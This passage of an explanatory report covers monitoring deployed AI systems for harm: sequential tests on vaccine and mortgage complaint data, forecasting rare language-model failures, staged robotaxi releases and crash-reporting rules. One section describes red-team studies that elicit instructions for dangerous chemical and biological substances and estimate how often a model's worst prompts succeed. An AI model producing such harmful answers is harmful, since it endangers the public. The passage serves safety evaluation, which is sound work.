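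The researchers tested the method on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. The reports came from a US government database that accepts them from patients, doctors and manufacturers. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and ran the test on the reports in order of arrival. The betting version, set to flag any group with more than twice its expected share of reports, would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 on March 23, 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on May 8, after 241.

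That is fast, but the researchers already knew which side effect to look for. The government didn't publish vaccination figures by age and sex combined, so they had to estimate the number of vaccinated young men by multiplying the share for that age group by the share for men. The reports contained no information on race, so the test couldn't have found a racial difference.

Their second experiment used 2019 mortgage applications to three large US lenders, with 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. No complaints existed, so the researchers simulated them. The figures below are averages for the betting test in simulations where rejected applicants with healthier finances were more likely to complain. Relative harm is how often a group's members were refused a loan despite a healthy level of debt, compared with the average.

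| Overrepresentation needed for an alarm | Reports before the first alarm | Relative harm of the group flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 638 | 1.70 |
| 1.4 times | 1,542 | 1.77 |
| 1.6 times | 4,157 | 1.82 |
| 1.8 times | 16,425 | 1.98 |

Requiring stronger evidence of harm made it take much longer to flag a group. The researchers suggest starting with a low threshold and raising it as reports come in, which the method allows. They also tried a faster, approximate test. In the unlikely case where applicants with worse finances complained more, one setting of that test flagged groups whose harm was on average only 5% above normal.

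The mortgage measure counts refusals of financially healthy applicants per member of a group, so it would rise with the share of the group that is financially healthy, even if lenders treated everyone alike. An investigator would need to check for this before accusing a lender.

Reports work best when people can see a bad outcome but not its cause. A rejected borrower knows about the rejection, but only combined reports can show that it fits a pattern. A pedestrian who waits an extra second for a robotaxi, or a shopper whose chatbot never mentions a cheaper brand, sees no bad outcome to report.

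Even when people complain, someone has to combine their complaints to find harms that no single case shows. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) found that many reporting systems focus on resolving individual cases and have no deliberate way to combine them. These systems seem to have changed little beyond those cases.

### Forecasting rare behavior before release

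All these methods detect harm only after it has happened. Developers would prefer to find problems beforehand, but a test with 1,000 prompts will probably miss a failure that happens once in a million conversations. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from a small test.

They begin by measuring each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model misbehaves when given that prompt. A prompt that works 1% of the time looks harmless if a tester tries it once. The researchers then look at how the riskiest prompt gets riskier as the number of prompts grows. If p is the elicitation probability of the riskiest of n prompts, they find that approximately

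ln(1/p) = C ÷ n^k

C and k are estimated from the ten riskiest prompts in the test. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts works 0.01% of the time and the riskiest of 1,000 works 0.1% of the time. The base-10 logarithm of the success rate has then shrunk in size by a quarter, from −4 to −3, and the rule predicts that every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts will shrink it by a quarter of its current size.

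| Number of prompts | ln(1/p) | Chance that the riskiest prompt works |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 5.4% |

Risk can also build up even if no single prompt is dangerous. If a million people each send a prompt with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance that at least one person gets one is about 63%.

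To check the rule, Jones and colleagues generated prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from all the prompts. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

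A forecast accurate only to within a factor of ten can still distinguish a failure that will probably never happen from one that will happen every day. The evidence is weaker for real use. Most of the tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation, rather than the probability of any answer that would help an attacker. The researchers also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach when one fails. The largest forecasts covered up to about a thousand times as many prompts as the test, far fewer than the billions a popular chatbot receives.

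More recently, researchers have tried to measure rare failures directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. It collects those answers and weights each one by how much less likely the original model was to give it. If the unsafe version gave harmful answers 10% of the time, and the original was 100,000 times less likely to give each one, the original's rate would be one in a million. A tester could estimate that rate from hundreds of samples instead of many millions.

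Another approach is to run a new model on prompts that resemble real use, as OpenAI does. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's simulation becomes imprecise once a behavior is rare enough.

None of this helps much with small biases, because the forecasts depend on a few prompts being much riskier than the rest. If a chatbot favors one brand by a tenth of a percentage point in every conversation, no prompt is riskier than the others, and developers would have to compare large numbers of ordinary answers to find the bias.

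### What the records leave out

Comparing groups requires knowing who belongs to them, and most companies don't record this. A robotaxi company doesn't know the age or race of the pedestrians its cars pass. It could guess from camera images, but wrong guesses mix the groups together and make the gap in error rates look smaller. If two groups are the same size and 20% of each is misclassified, the measured gap is 60% of the real one. Detecting a real difference between 1.0 and 1.1 errors per 10,000 encounters would then take about 46 million encounters per group instead of 16.5 million.

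Guessing also means a company analyzes the faces of people who never agreed to it. Where people can be asked, as with job applicants or chatbot users, a separate body could hold their answers, match them to outcomes using coded identifiers and give the company only totals. Small totals can still identify people. Anyone who read that a fleet had injured one wheelchair user in a particular town in March could probably find out who it was.

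Pooling results can hide harm even when the records are perfect. The hiring software's adverse impact appeared only when researchers tested each position. The remedy is disaggregation, or splitting the results by place, position or group, but this leaves less data in each part and makes false alarms more likely. With 115 groups and a 10% overall risk of a false alarm, a betting test raises an alarm only when the skeptic has $1,150 instead of $10. That takes about three times as long, since the skeptic's wealth grows by a roughly constant percentage. The delay is considerable but tolerable compared with the effect of halving the gap, which would make the wait about four times as long. In the vaccine data, Dai and colleagues found that correcting for the number of groups made little difference.

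Software updates can also hide a bias or make a finding out of date. If a company released new software every two months, a 22-month study would cover 11 versions. A bias in one version might not show up in the average, and the company might have removed a bias by the time the study found it. Chugg and colleagues show that their test still works when the model changes during an audit. But an alarm then means only that the groups had different error rates at some point, so an auditor would need results for each version to know whether the current one is biased.

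### What a staged release adds

When every car gets the same update on the same day, nobody can tell what would have happened without it. If a company gives the update to randomly chosen cars first, it can compare them with the cars still waiting. Random assignment would allow the same comparison for the school-bus fix. How much the company learns depends on how many cars get the update first.

Companies usually release a new version to a small share of the fleet first, which limits the damage if something goes badly wrong. This works well for finding large faults but poorly for small ones. Suppose 5% of cars have the new version. If it doubled the error rate from 1 to 2 in 10,000, the company would have a good chance of noticing after about 160,000 encounters with the new version, or 3.2 million across the fleet. If it raised the rate to only 1.1 in 10,000, the fleet would need about 180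 million encounters, or 33 million if half the cars had each version. A sensible plan is therefore to start small, stop if a sequential test raises an alarm, and otherwise spend some time at an even split before finishing the release.

The company should also compare the groups within each version. In this invented example, the update is an improvement overall:

| Errors per 10,000 encounters | Group A | Group B | Gap |
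|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| New version | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

All of the benefit goes to group A, so engineers know where to work next. Detecting a 0.3 increase in the gap would take about 3.6 million encounters in each of the four cells, or about 14 million in all.

A staged release can't reveal a bias that both versions share, because comparing them would show no difference. It also fails when one version affects the other's results. If the updated cars stop blocking a junction, the older cars behind them will move faster too. Companies can reduce this problem by switching whole neighborhoods between versions on randomly chosen days, but this gives them fewer independent comparisons, so they need a longer trial.

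### What regulators require

US rules require companies to report crashes but not the information needed to calculate crash rates. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) applies to more than 100 named companies that make or operate automated vehicles or advanced driver-assistance systems. They must report a crash within five days if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For driverless systems, they must also report within five days any crash that requires a tow truck, and they must report many crashes that only damage property by the middle of the following month.

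NHTSA reviewed the order in 2026, decided to keep it in its current form, and plans to make it a permanent regulation (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026). Some commenters had asked the agency to collect the number of miles each fleet drives. NHTSA declined, saying that the order was an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies, and that the agency could ask for mileage during an investigation.

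The missing mileage makes the public data easy to misread. If a company's reported crashes rose from 100 to 300 while its cars drove four times as far, its crash rate would fall by a quarter, but outsiders would see only that crashes had tripled. Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep the driving system's version confidential. If NHTSA agrees, outsiders can't match crashes to versions, so they can't judge whether an update worked.

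The order also covers only physical impacts, so it doesn't require a company to report a robotaxi that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anything. NHTSA considered requiring reports of near-misses but decided that the burden on companies would be too great.

Another gap is that the order applies only once a company has notice of a crash. Consumer Reports (2026) argues that this rewards companies for not looking. It cites two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's driver-assistance system. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other when federal investigators called a month later, even though it was already collecting data from its cars for other purposes. NHTSA replied that notice can come from any source, including news reports and customers. That is true, but it doesn't require a company to search its own data. The problem is probably smaller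 for robotaxis, since their operators watch them closely.

A voluntary program might have filled some of these gaps. NHTSA proposed one, called AV STEP, to evaluate automated vehicles and make information about them public, but withdrew the proposal, according to Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, including hiring software, to actively collect and analyze data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. Another article lets people complain to the authorities. The monitoring duty was originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it for hiring software until as late as December 2027. Automated cars mostly come under separate vehicle-approval rules, which have their own requirements for reporting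 safety in service.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to monitor how authorized vehicles perform and publish a report every year. The government aims to have the Act fully in effect in the second half of 2027. In January 2026, a United Nations working party endorsed a text on automated driving systems that would require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service and report safety problems to the authorities.

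None of these monitoring duties expressly requires companies to publish outcomes by age, sex, race or disability. The US order comes closest by singling out vulnerable road users, but that category groups a child on foot with an adult on a motorcycle. A regulator could ask companies to report, for each software version and without naming anyone, how many times their cars met children, adults and wheelchair users, and how often the cars braked late for each group.
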